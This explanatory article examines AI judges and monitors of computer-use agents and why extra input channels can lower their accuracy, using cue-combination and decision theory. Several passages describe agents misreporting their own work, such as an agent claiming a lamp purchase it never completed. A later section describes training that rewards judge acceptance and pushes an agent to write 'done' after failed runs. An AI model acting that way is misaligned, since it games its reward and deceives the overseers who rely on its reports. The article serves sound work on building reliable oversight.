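# When Extra Input Channels Degrade Judgment in Multimodal AI Monitors and Evaluators

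## What AI judges of agents read, and how to tell whether an input hurts

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software. It receives a picture or description of the screen, then clicks, types and scrolls until it stops and reports a result. To check whether the agent completed the task, developers increasingly use a second AI model, called a judge, which reads the record of the run and returns a verdict, usually success or fail. Some judges, called monitors, look instead for harmful or unwanted actions, often while the agent is still running. The record, called a trajectory, shows step by step what the agent saw, what it wrote as its reasoning and what it did.

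A judge's input channels can include screenshots, a text outline of the page, a list of actions and the agent's own words. In tests on real judges, adding a channel sometimes changes nothing and sometimes makes the judge worse. One would expect an extra channel to help, or at least do no harm, since the judge could ignore it.

### Why the judge is an AI model

The alternative to an AI judge is a hand-written check, a small program that inspects, for example, a shop's database or a saved file after the run. Somebody has to write one for every task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks cover only a handful of curated tasks and cannot run on old recordings, because there is no live machine left to inspect. Checks can also be too rigid. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent asked to name the national park closest to Maine's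 largest city. It answered correctly in a full sentence but failed because the check accepted only the words "Acadia National Park".

People judge better than AI judges but much more slowly. Labeling the 1,019 runs in OSReward took about 800 hours of human work, or about 47 minutes per run, including three independent readings of each run and the later reviews. By the same group's count, a modest round of reinforcement learning (200 updates, 16 tasks per update, 16 attempts per task) needs 51,200 verdicts. At 47 minutes each, people would need around 40,000 hours to produce them.

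### One run, five channels

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a blue desk lamp for under $30. The agent searches an online shop, opens the page of a $24 lamp, clicks "Add to Cart" and stops without checking out, so the task has failed. Lù and colleagues report a similar real run, in which an agent told to buy cereal stopped with the box in the cart and the judge accepted the run as a purchase.

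| Channel | Modality | What it holds at the end of the lamp run | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | image | product page, "Added to cart" banner, a "1" beside the cart icon, a checkout button | environment |
| Accessibility tree | text | the same page as an outline of labeled elements | environment |
| Action log | text | click search box; type "blue desk lamp"; click first result; click "Add to Cart"; stop | agent's commands |
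| Stated reasoning | text | "The lamp is $24, under the limit. Adding it completes the purchase." | agent |
| Closing message | text | "I bought the blue desk lamp for $24." | agent |

The accessibility tree is the least familiar of these. Browsers build it for screen readers, and it lists the elements of a page by role and label. For the lamp page it might include these lines:

```
status "Blue desk lamp added to cart"
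link "Cart, 1 item"
button "Proceed to checkout"
```

In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), one text box on a web form took more than 100 lines of HTML, the page's source code, but only two lines of the accessibility tree. The tree leaves things out, though. Many sites have buttons without labels, and a tree may not show which of two overlapping windows is on top. Applications that draw their contents onto a single canvas, such as Google Sheets or Figma, expose few separate elements to the tree. A screenshot shows layout and overlap, but lacks hidden attributes and anything below the visible part of the page. Models also often misjudge the position of very small targets in a screenshot, such as the 24-pixel day cells of a date picker.

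"Screenshots" can also refer to different inputs, because a long run produces dozens of them and not every judge reads them all. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) contrasts judges that read every screenshot, judges that read the 30 to 50 top-ranked ones and judges that read only the last few. A judge with the full set has to find the relevant screenshot among many others, while a judge with the last few may never see it. If the agent in the lamp run had gone back to the shop's home page before stopping, the final screenshot would show little more than a "1" beside the cart. Timing also matters, because some recorders take the screenshot before each action, so the last one can show a button but not what clicking it did.

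A modality is the kind of signal a channel carries: text, image or sound. Four of the five channels above share one modality. Giving the tree to a judge that already reads the action log adds a channel but not a modality. The modality can also change while the source stays the same. One judge that Lù and colleagues tested has a version that reads the final screenshot as an image and another that reads a caption of it written by a different model. So when adding a screenshot makes a judge do worse, the cause could be what the picture shows or how the model handles pictures, and a test that changes both at once cannot separate them.

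### Who wrote the evidence

For judging, who produces an input (the last column of the table) probably matters more than its modality. The screenshot and the tree come from the environment, but the agent being judged writes the reasoning and the closing message, and both can be wrong in ways that make the run look better than it was. *SmartSnap* (2025) treats an agent's summary of its own work as inherently untrustworthy, because an agent rewarded by a judge has an incentive to omit failures.

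The action log reliably shows that the agent issued a click, but not that the click worked. *SmartSnap* therefore pairs each action with the observation that directly follows it and accepts only such pairs as evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls observations of the task's state "attested" and records of what the agent intended or claimed "asserted". Its judge may use an asserted item to decide where to look next, but can never mark a requirement as met on that basis alone. A screenshot from before an action counts as asserted evidence about that action's result, so images can also be the weaker kind of evidence.

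In the lamp run, the agent's reasoning and closing message describe a completed purchase, but the log contains no checkout step, and the screenshot and the tree both show an item still in the cart. A judge that weighs all five channels correctly returns "fail", which it could not do from the agent's words alone.

Even a true closing message may not show whether the agent found evidence for its answer. *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions from websites, separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the agent ever had the needed evidence on screen, and whether that evidence supports the answer. An agent that guesses correctly therefore still fails on evidence.

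### How a vision-language model reads the mixture

Judges that read screenshots are mostly vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A language model turns each token, a short piece of text, into a vector (a list of numbers) and works on the resulting sequence of vectors. A vision-language model also turns images into vectors of the same length and puts them into the same sequence.

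The published designs turn images into tokens in similar ways. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A small network then converts these vectors to the length the language model uses, often merging neighboring ones. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) models, each 2 × 2 block of patches becomes one visual token. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarizing an earlier Qwen model, describes the image vectors as then entering the context like the embedding of any other token. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the same joint processing of visual and text tokens in the newer Qwen3.5.

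An image can lose detail before it reaches the language model. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 divides an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, so each token covers 56 × 56 pixels. Commercial developers publish less about how their models work internally, but their pricing rules give some idea. Anthropic counts one token per 28 × 28 pixels and shrinks images that exceed 1,568 tokens on its standard tier or 4,784 on its high-resolution tier. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot comes to 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens, so the standard tier shrinks it to about 1456 × 819 pixels. A 24-pixel calendar cell then ends up 18 pixels wide, less than half the area of a single token.

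Images also use many tokens. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* lists a 1024 × 1024 picture at 1,229 tokens. Five full-size screenshots on Anthropic's high-resolution tier use more than 13,000, while the lamp agent's closing message uses perhaps a dozen.

The most important feature of these designs for judging is that all inputs end up in one sequence. No component estimates how trustworthy each channel is and weights it accordingly. The model learns any such weighting in training or picks it up from the prompt. Sun and colleagues' prompt for OSReward, for instance, includes a warning that the action history may wrongly claim success.

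### Scoring a judge

Researchers score a judge by running it on trajectories that already have a reference label, from human readers or a hand-written check. The table below gives invented counts for one judge on the same 100 runs, of which 40 succeeded and 60 failed. The judge always gets the task and the agent's actions and reasoning, but it gets the screenshot and the tree only in some conditions.

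| Added input | Successes accepted (of 40) | Failures accepted (of 60) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32 | 24 | 57.1% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 68% |
| Screenshot | 32 | 12 | 72.7% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 80% |
| Tree | 36 | 20 | 64.3% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 76% |
| Both | 34 | 16 | 68.0% | 85.0% | 75.6% | 78% |

Precision is the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded. With the screenshot alone, the judge accepts 44 runs, 32 of them correctly, so its precision is 32/44, or 72.7%. Recall is the share of true successes that the judge accepts, here 32/40. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and it is high only when both are. Accuracy is the share of all 100 verdicts that match the reference label.

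People who use a judge to filter training data focus mostly on precision, because the next agent learns a mistake from every failed run the judge accepts. All these figures use "success" as the positive class. For a monitor, the positive class is usually "harmful", so recall is the share of harmful runs it catches, and its figures can't be compared directly with those of a judge of success.

A false success is a failed run that the agent reports as completed, like the lamp run. The term applies regardless of the judge's verdict. If the judge accepts the run, that verdict is a false positive.

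The reference labels also contain errors. On one set of desktop tasks, VeriCUA's judge accepted 28 runs that the official check had marked as failed, and Sun and colleagues report that the official check was wrong in about 18 of them. Because of such errors, an input channel that makes a judge more accurate can appear to make it less accurate.

### When a channel hurts

The four rows of the table make up a four-way ablation, in which the judge gets both channels, each one alone, or neither. An ablation is a test that removes or changes one input and measures the effect on the result. Lù and colleagues ran this comparison with a screenshot and an accessibility tree. When their judge got neither, it still received the web addresses, the actions and the agent's reasoning.

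A channel hurts if the judge does worse with it than without it, everything else staying the same. For a score $M$ and channels $A$ and $B$, adding $B$ to $A$ hurts when

$$M(A,B) < M(A).$$

In the invented table, adding the tree to the screenshot lowers accuracy from 80% to 78%, so the tree hurts. But the tree alone raises accuracy from 68% to 76%, so it does contain useful evidence, and adding the screenshot to the tree helps. Whether a channel hurts therefore depends on which other channels the judge has. A study that reports only "both" and "neither" would show a ten-point gain, but not that accuracy is higher with the screenshot alone.

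A claim that an extra input hurts also has to specify the score, because one score can rise while another falls. The same step from screenshot to both channels raises recall from 80% to 85% but lowers precision by almost five points. Suppose instead that the judge with both channels had accepted 36 successes and 16 failures. Accuracy would stay at 80%, as with the screenshot alone, but the judge would be more lenient, accepting four more successes and four more failures. That might suit someone short of training examples, but it would be worse for someone worried about training on failures.

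Saying that a judge could use its evidence better is a much weaker criticism than saying that an added channel hurts it. Suppose the judge scored 80% without the added channel and 82% with it, while an ideal observer (a calculated benchmark that makes the best possible use of the given evidence) could reach 88% with both. The judge would be wasting information, but the added channel would still have helped it by two points.

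An unchanged average can also hide many verdict flips, which are changes in the judgment of a single trajectory when the input or the random sampling changes. Suppose adding the tree makes the judge accept two successes it had rejected and reject two it had accepted, and does the same among the failures. Eight verdicts have flipped, but every figure in the table stays the same. This hardly matters for a leaderboard, but it does for reinforcement learning, where each verdict is a reward. OSReward (Sun et al.) found that sampling the same judge again on the same input flips 6–9% of verdicts, so a flip rate after removing a channel means little unless it exceeds that range.

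Chance affects the averages too. Because the judge reads the same runs under each condition, the only evidence of harm comes from runs where the judge is right under one condition and wrong under the other. Suppose the two-point drop in the table came from five runs that turned wrong and three that turned right. If the tree made no difference, the gap between those two counts would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{5+3} \approx 2.8$ runs, which is more than the drop. On 1,000 runs with the same rates, the drop would be 20 runs and the standard error about 9, which begins to look like a real effect.

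## Theory: when a second source of evidence should help and when it misleads

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that extra evidence that takes no effort or money to obtain cannot lower the expected utility of a reasoner who uses it correctly. If a judge scores 80% on average with a screenshot but 78% with a screenshot and an accessibility tree, at least one of the proof's assumptions must have failed. No real judge is an ideal reasoner, but checking which assumptions failed can help locate the problem.

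### Why free evidence cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier, which Torsell (2024) retells in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Someone who plans to bet on a horse can work out its chances from the name of the jockey alone, or from the jockey and many other facts. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why we should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that it leads to better decisions. Torsell finds versions of the same argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

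A small example shows the whole proof. Suppose a judge must accept or reject 100 runs, knows that 40 of them succeeded, and earns one point for each correct verdict. The final screenshot shows an order confirmation page in 30 of the successes and in 6 of the failures. The table below gives the points each verdict would earn.

| Verdict | Confirmation page (36 runs) | No confirmation page (64 runs) | Total |
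|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Reject | 6 | 54 | 60 |

A judge that ignores the screenshot has to choose one row for all runs, so its best option is to reject everything, which earns 60 points. A judge that uses the screenshot can choose the better cell in each column and earn 30 + 54 = 84. Choosing the better cell in each column can never do worse than choosing one row, because the judge can still pick the same row every time.

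For the general version, let $P(H_i)$ be the probability of hypothesis $i$, $P(E_k \mid H_i)$ the probability of seeing evidence $k$ if that hypothesis is true, and $u_{ij}$ the payoff of act $j$ under it. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

The left side is the expected payoff of looking at the evidence before choosing, and the right side is the expected payoff of choosing without looking. They are equal only when one act is best, or tied for best, whatever the evidence is. If the confirmation page had appeared in 32 failures instead of 6, "reject" would be the better verdict in both columns, and looking at the screenshot would not change the expected payoff.

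The same argument applies to a second channel, with the judge's beliefs after reading the screenshot as the starting point and the tree as the new evidence. It also applies to evidence that already exists, because, as Good pointed out, consulting a record is itself an observation. A judge reviewing a finished trajectory is consulting a record in this sense.

The mathematician David Blackwell had proved a more general result in the early 1950s. If one source of information is at least as informative as another, it gives at least as high an expected payoff in every decision problem, provided the user picks the best act for each resulting belief. A source is at least as informative as another if someone who has it could simulate the other by adding random noise, without knowing the truth. Someone with a screenshot and a tree can simulate having only the screenshot by discarding the tree, so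 the pair is at least as informative as the screenshot alone. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives this as a basic intuition about comparing signals.

### What the theorem assumes

For a judge, the assumptions come to roughly this:

- The judge updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using probabilities that match how often things really happen. Good's proof uses the reasoner's own probabilities, so strictly it shows that a coherent reasoner *expects* to gain. One of Hosiasson's two arguments adds the assumption that those probabilities equal the real frequencies, and then the gain is real too.
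- After updating, the judge gives the best verdict for its new beliefs.
- Reading the evidence costs nothing, which includes any loss of attention to other evidence.
- Reading it does not change the run, the evidence or the value of a verdict.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives several cases in which the last assumption fails. In one, a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography can look up who the villain is before choosing between them. Looking would spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose without looking. The closest parallel in judging is an agent that changes how it writes its closing messages after learning during training that the judge reads them.

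The theorem also holds only on average. A misleading banner can make even an ideal judge get a run wrong that it would otherwise have gotten right. So a single verdict that flips from right to wrong isn't evidence of faulty reasoning, but a fall in accuracy over many runs is.

Correct updating is the assumption that can be relaxed least. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, considers reasoners whose beliefs are some fixed distortion of the correct ones. Among them, only those who follow Bayes' rule exactly are never worse off with more information in any decision problem and always better off with it in at least one.

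One of Whitmeyer's examples can be adapted to a judge that accepts or rejects runs. Suppose the judge gains 20 points for accepting a successful run, loses 30 for accepting a failed one and gets zero for rejecting. It should then accept only if the chance of success is above 60%. The judge starts at 50%, so it rejects every run and scores zero. Now it gets a channel with two possible signals. The low signal proves that the run failed. The high signal appears in eight of nine runs and should raise the judge's estimate to 56%, which is still too low to accept. If the judge overreacts and raises its estimate to 62.5%, it accepts every run with a high signal. It then loses an average of 1.67 points per run, counting the ones it rejects, so it does worse than it did without the channel, even though the channel's information is accurate.

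Underreacting to evidence is safer than overreacting, because a judge that moves only part of the way from its starting belief to the correct one can't do worse than it would with no evidence. But it can do worse with more evidence than with less. Take a judge that always moves half as far as it should, and a channel that puts the correct belief at 0% in a third of runs and at 75% in the rest. In the second group, the judge moves from 50% to 62.5%, accepts those runs, and earns an average of 5 per run across both groups. If a more detailed channel splits the second group into equal halves, with correct beliefs of 62.5% and 87.5%, the judge moves only to 56% and 69%. It then rejects the 62.5% runs, which it should have accepted, and its average falls to 4.58. A cautious judge might therefore do better with two channels than with none, but best with one.

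An AI judge with fixed weights applies a decision rule that was set before the new evidence arrived. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study such rules, including a frozen prediction model. They split the expected loss into the loss an ideal user of the same data would suffer and an "incompatibility cost", the extra loss from using the fixed rule instead. Adding a channel can never raise the ideal user's loss, but it can raise the incompatibility cost by more than it lowers that loss.

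They also prove that, for rules whose decisions depend only on the correct belief, more information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of that belief. Concave means that no straight line between two points on the curve passes above it. The shape matters because evidence replaces one belief with a spread of possible beliefs that average out to it. In the overreaction example, the judge's expected loss is 0 at a belief of 0%, 0 at 50% and 1.875 at 56%. A line from the first point to the last is well above the curve at 50%, at a height of 1.67, which is the judge's expected loss with the extra evidence.

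### Weighing two noisy measurements

We can most easily work out how much overreaction is too much when the judge estimates a quantity. Suppose it has to estimate how many fields of a long form an agent filled in correctly, and has two pieces of evidence, or cues. Reading A comes from the screenshot and has an error variance of 1, so it is typically off by about one field. Reading B comes from the action log and has an error variance of 9, so it is typically off by about three. For now, assume that both are right on average and that their errors are independent.

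If the judge puts weight $w$ on B and the rest on A, its estimate is $(1-w)A + wB$, with error variance

$$V(w) = (1-w)^2\sigma_A^2 + w^2\sigma_B^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2} = \frac{r_B}{r_A+r_B}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sigma^2},$$

where $r$ is the reliability of a cue. This is reliability weighting: each cue counts in proportion to its reliability. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011), in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, use it as the starting point for models of how people combine their senses. The reliabilities also add up, so the combined estimate is never worse than the better cue. In the example the ideal weight on B is 0.1, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.9.

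With any other weight, the variance is

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + (w-w^*)^2(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2).$$

The variance is a parabola in $w$, the weight on B, with its lowest point at $w^*$. Using A alone means $w=0$, so by symmetry the variance returns to A's level at $w=2w^*$. Adding B therefore increases the variance when its weight is more than twice the ideal.

| Weight on B | Error variance |
|---|---|
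| 0 (A alone) | 1.00 |
| 0.1 (ideal) | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 2.50 |

A weaker cue has a smaller ideal weight, which leaves less room for error in weighting it. A plain average of cues A and B is less accurate than A alone whenever B's variance is more than three times A's. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) compared language models' estimates with equal weighting and other rules. The models' estimates did not uniformly improve when they got text and images together.

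The possible gain is also small when the cues are unequal. The drop in variance from 1 to 0.9 cuts the typical error by only about 5%. *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* (Scarfe, 2022) reports that the benefit is greatest when two cues are equally reliable, where the typical error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and falls off quickly as their reliabilities diverge. Adding a much weaker channel therefore risks a large loss of accuracy for a small possible gain.

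A judge can also perform poorly even when its weights look right on average. Scarfe discusses a model in which people follow one cue at a time and switch between cues instead of combining them. Suppose readings A and B have error variances of 1 and 9, and a judge reports A on 90% of runs and B on the other 10%. Its average weights are ideal, but its error variance is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.8$, which is twice the ideal figure of 0.9 and worse than using A alone.

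Even with ideal weights, adding B can hurt if it makes the judge read A less accurately, for instance because a long tree distracts it from the screenshot. This breaks the assumption that evidence can be added without making anything else worse. B adds $1/9$ to the total reliability, so the judge does worse overall if A's reliability falls by more than that, which happens when A's variance rises from 1 to above 1.125.

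All these comparisons are with the better single cue. Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, argue that this is the right test of whether someone benefits from combining cues, but that the better cue has to be chosen separately for each person. Most studies they surveyed compared group averages instead, which can falsely show a benefit in up to 100% of simulated experiments.

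The same mistake could occur in a study of several judge models. Suppose one model scores 80% with screenshots and 70% with trees, another does the reverse, and each uses only its better channel when it has both. The average score is 75% with either channel alone and 80% with both, although neither model gained anything from the second channel.

### Biased cues and shared errors

So far, each reading has been right on average. Now suppose B is off by a constant amount $b$. An action log might, for example, count every field the agent typed into, including those that the website then rejected. If the judge doesn't correct for this, the expected squared error is

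$$(1-w)^2\sigma_A^2 + w^2(\sigma_B^2+b^2),$$

so the bias acts like extra variance in B. The ideal weight falls to $\sigma_A^2/(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+b^2)$, and the point at which B starts to hurt is again twice that. In the example, a bias of four fields lowers the ideal weight from 0.1 to 0.038 and the threshold from 0.2 to 0.077.

If a judge still gives B a weight of 0.1, which would be right for an unbiased cue, its expected squared error is now 1.06, and it would do better using A alone. In general, weights based only on reliability become harmful once $b^2$ exceeds $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$, which here means a bias of just over three fields.

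The spread of the judge's estimates may not reveal the harm. Their variance is still 0.9, lower than with A alone, so a consistency check would show an improvement even though the estimates now center on the wrong number. Scarfe warns of the same problem in research on the senses, where combining cues can make estimates more precise but less accurate because the most reliable cue is not necessarily the least biased.

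Errors can also be shared. An agent that wrongly believes it has saved a file will usually express that belief both in its reasoning and in its closing message. A screenshot and a caption written from it will share whatever the screenshot failed to capture. If the errors of A and B have correlation $\rho$, the variance becomes

$$V(w) = (1-w)^2\sigma_A^2 + w^2\sigma_B^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

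Take standard deviations of 1 and 2. A judge that assumes independence gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. If the errors really are independent, the variance is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.8, the same weights give

$$0.64 + 0.16 + 2(0.2)(0.8)(0.8)(1)(2) = 1.31,$$

which is worse than A alone. Harm already begins at a correlation of about 0.31.

The best weight on B is now

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_A^2-\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

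The optimal weight on B is zero when $\rho = \sigma_A/\sigma_B$, which is 0.5 here, and negative at higher correlations (*Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, 2016). At a correlation of 0.8 it is −1/3, so the ideal estimate is $\tfrac{4}{3}A - \tfrac{1}{3}B$, and any positive weight on B makes the estimate worse than using A alone.

The weight is negative because B tends to err in the same direction as A, but by more. When A is one unit too high, B is on average 1.6 units too high. So if B comes out above A, both are probably too high, and the best estimate lies below A. With this weight the variance is 0.8, the same as it would be with independent errors. An ideal observer therefore gains as much from B as before, but only if it knows about the correlation.

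Landy and colleagues show that when errors are normally distributed but correlated, the best rule is still a weighted average, with weights that account for the correlation. Ma and colleagues calculate two versions of their benchmark for language models, one that corrects for bias and correlation and one that uses only the variances. A judge rarely has the data to make these corrections. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* warns that guessing the correlation is risky when the best weight is negative, because the result then depends strongly on the correlation's exact value.

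### Yes-or-no verdicts

Most judges return a verdict, not a number of fields. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, treats the evidence behind a verdict as a single noisy number. The observer says yes if that number is above a cutoff. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) defines sensitivity, written $d'$, as the distance between the average signals in the two kinds of case, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For a judge, the two kinds of case are successful and failed runs.

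Suppose a judge has two independent signals with sensitivities $d_1$ and $d_2$, both with a noise level of 1, and simply adds them. The distance between successes and failures becomes $d_1+d_2$. The variances of the noise also add up, so its standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{2}$, and the judge's sensitivity is

$$d'_{\text{sum}} = \frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This is lower than $d_1$ when $d_2 < (\sqrt{2}-1)d_1$. An equal-weight sum therefore performs worse than the stronger signal alone if the weaker signal is less than about 41% as sensitive.

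If half of all runs succeed and the cutoff is halfway between the two averages, a signal with a sensitivity of 2 is 84.1% accurate by itself, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 is 59.9% accurate. Adding the two with equal weights gives 81.2%, about three points worse than using the stronger signal alone. The ideal observer instead weights each signal in proportion to its sensitivity, which gives a combined sensitivity of $\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2}$. This raises accuracy to 84.9%, a gain of less than one point over the stronger signal.

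The limit is again about twice the ideal weight. If $q = d_2/d_1$, the ideal weight on the weaker signal relative to the stronger one is $q$, and adding the weaker signal does harm above a relative weight of $2q/(1-q^2)$. In this example, the ideal is 0.25 and the limit is 0.53.

A judge's cutoff can be wrong even when its channel weights are right. For example, a channel might make every run look better, raising the signal by half a unit for successes and failures alike. If a judge with a sensitivity of 2 keeps its old cutoff, it will accept 93.3% of successes instead of 84.1%, but also 30.9% of failures instead of 15.9%, and its accuracy will drop to 81.2%. The judge can still distinguish successes from failures as well as before, so moving the cutoff would fully restore its accuracy without reweighting the channels.

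Another way to combine evidence for a verdict is to add log-odds, which puts all evidence on one scale. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Each piece of evidence multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often that evidence appears after a success than after a failure. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, apply this to a choice between an answer supported by a text and one supported by an image:

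$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the log-odds before seeing either source, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, and the $\beta$s are weights. If the two sources are independent, a correct reasoner has $\beta_T=\beta_V=1$. The noisier source doesn't need a smaller weight, because its $e$ is already closer to zero. Barua and colleagues define integration bias as the ratio $\beta_T/\beta_V$. In fits to four vision-language models, they found ratios both above and below one.

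Shared errors do more damage when a judge adds log-odds than when it averages. If the judge averages a reading with an exact copy of it, the estimate stays the same. If it adds the log-odds of both, it counts the same evidence twice. A screenshot with a likelihood ratio of 4 should move the judge from 50% to 80%. A caption that only repeats the screenshot should leave the estimate at 80%, but a judge that treats the caption as independent evidence goes to 94%.

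### Evidence about two different things

In all these calculations, the two cues are about the same thing. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (2026) uses the example of a hunter who hears a chirp and sees a branch move. If a bird caused both, the branch helps the hunter aim. If the wind moved the branch, using that cue makes the aim worse, however clearly the hunter saw it. Combining two cues that have different causes as if they shared one is called forced fusion.

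Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, describe an ideal observer that first asks whether two cues have a common cause. They developed it for sights and sounds, and it predicted where people located a sound much better than forced fusion did. The model has four parameters: the noise in each of the two senses, the spread of positions the observer expects, and the prior probability $p$ that the two cues have one cause. Writing $C=1$ for one cause and $C=2$ for two, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) gives the probability of a common cause as

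$$P(C=1\mid x_A,x_B)=\frac{P(x_A,x_B\mid C=1)\,p}{P(x_A,x_B\mid C=1)\,p+P(x_A,x_B\mid C=2)\,(1-p)}.$$

The observer then makes two estimates, one that combines the cues, weighting each by its reliability, and one that uses only the relevant cue. Its final answer is the average of the two estimates, weighted by the probabilities that the cues have one cause or two.

As a result, a cue loses influence when it disagrees too much with the other cue. In the form example, the error variance is 1 for the screenshot and 9 for the log. Suppose runs usually end with about 30 fields filled in, give or take 10, the screenshot reading is 30, and the two readings are equally likely beforehand to have one cause or two. There could be two causes if, for example, the log is from an earlier attempt, before the page reloaded and cleared the form.

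| Log reading | Probability of one cause | Shift under forced fusion | Shift under causal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 69% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 39% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 3% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The shift is how many fields the log moves the estimate away from 30. Under forced fusion, it keeps growing as the two readings move further apart. Under causal inference, it grows at first and then almost disappears, because two readings of the same form are very unlikely to differ by ten fields.

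A similar problem arises when a log and a screenshot come from different moments. In the lamp run, the log ends with a click on "Add to Cart". Suppose the last screenshot shows an empty cart, and the judge does not know whether it was taken before or after the click. If it was taken after, the click probably failed. But an empty cart is expected before the click, so an earlier screenshot is no evidence of whether the click worked. The "cause" here is the state of the cart at one particular moment.

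As an example with invented numbers, suppose 95% of such clicks work, and a screenshot taken after a working click still shows an empty cart 2% of the time because the page is slow to update. A judge that sees an empty cart and assumes the screenshot came after the click concludes that there is only a 28% chance the click worked. Another judge starts by treating the screenshot as equally likely to have come before or after the click. The cart is certain to be empty if the screenshot came before, but has only a 6.9% chance of being empty if it came after. From the same screenshot, this judge should conclude that there is about a 6% chance it came after the click and a 91% chance the click worked.

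The prior matters a great deal. Körding and colleagues could treat it as fixed in their experiments, but they note that outside the laboratory it depends on time delays, context and many other factors. A timestamp or a description of how the recorder works would give a judge much of this information. If the judge is 99% sure that the recorder takes screenshots after each action, the chance that the click worked falls to 36%, and the judge should suspect that it failed. A judge that always attributes conflicts to timing would miss such failures, so never combining the channels is also a mistake.

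### A channel written by the agent being judged

An agent's closing message is evidence about the run, but often weak evidence. Suppose that 95% of successful runs and 80% of failed runs end with the agent writing "done". These figures are invented. The likelihood ratio is $0.95/0.80 = 1.19$, so the message should move even odds only to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.80} = 54\%.$$

A judge that treats "done" as five times as likely after a success as after a failure raises its estimated chance of success from 50% to $5/6$, or 83%. The absence of "done" is much more informative than its presence. It occurs in 5% of successes and 20% of failures, so it should lower the estimate from 50% to 20%.

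The harm from trusting the message too much is easier to see when the judge also has a screenshot. Suppose the screenshot looks right in 75% of successes and 25% of failures, independently of the message, and half of all runs succeed. The table compares a judge that sees only the screenshot, a judge that also sees the message and weighs it correctly, and a judge that sees both but believes only 19% of failures end in "done", which would make the message five times as likely after a success as after a failure.

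| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot alone | 75% | 25% | 75.0% |
| Screenshot and message, correct weight | 71% | 20% | 75.6% |
| Screenshot and message, too much trust | 95% | 80% | 57.5% |

The judge with the correct weight accepts a run only if the screenshot looks right and the agent wrote "done", which raises its score by about half a point. For the overtrusting judge, a bad screenshot lowers the odds of success by a factor of three, but "done" raises them by a factor of five. It therefore accepts every run that ends in "done" and rejects the rest, as it would without the screenshot, so adding the message lowers its score by 17.5 points.

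This is also overreaction, but here the source can choose what evidence to send. Whitmeyer cites earlier work with Konstantin von Beringe showing that a malevolent party can always exploit someone who overreacts to information but never someone who underreacts. Something similar can happen with an agent that has no bad intentions. If training rewards the agent whenever the judge accepts a run, writing "done" after a failure increases its reward, and it will probably do so in a larger share of its failures.

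Once it reaches 95%, the message carries no information, and the correct answer after reading the message is 50%. A judge that learned the true rates from older recordings would still answer 54%, a small error, while the overtrusting judge would still answer 83%.

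## Experiments on people: conflicting senses and added information

Psychologists developed much of the theory of cue combination to explain human perception, and they have tested it most thoroughly there. In their experiments, a second sense usually helps unless the experimenter makes it misleading. Other researchers have measured whether extra material helps people assess students, suspected liars or musicians. Often it doesn't, and sometimes it makes people less accurate.

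### When sight overrides touch

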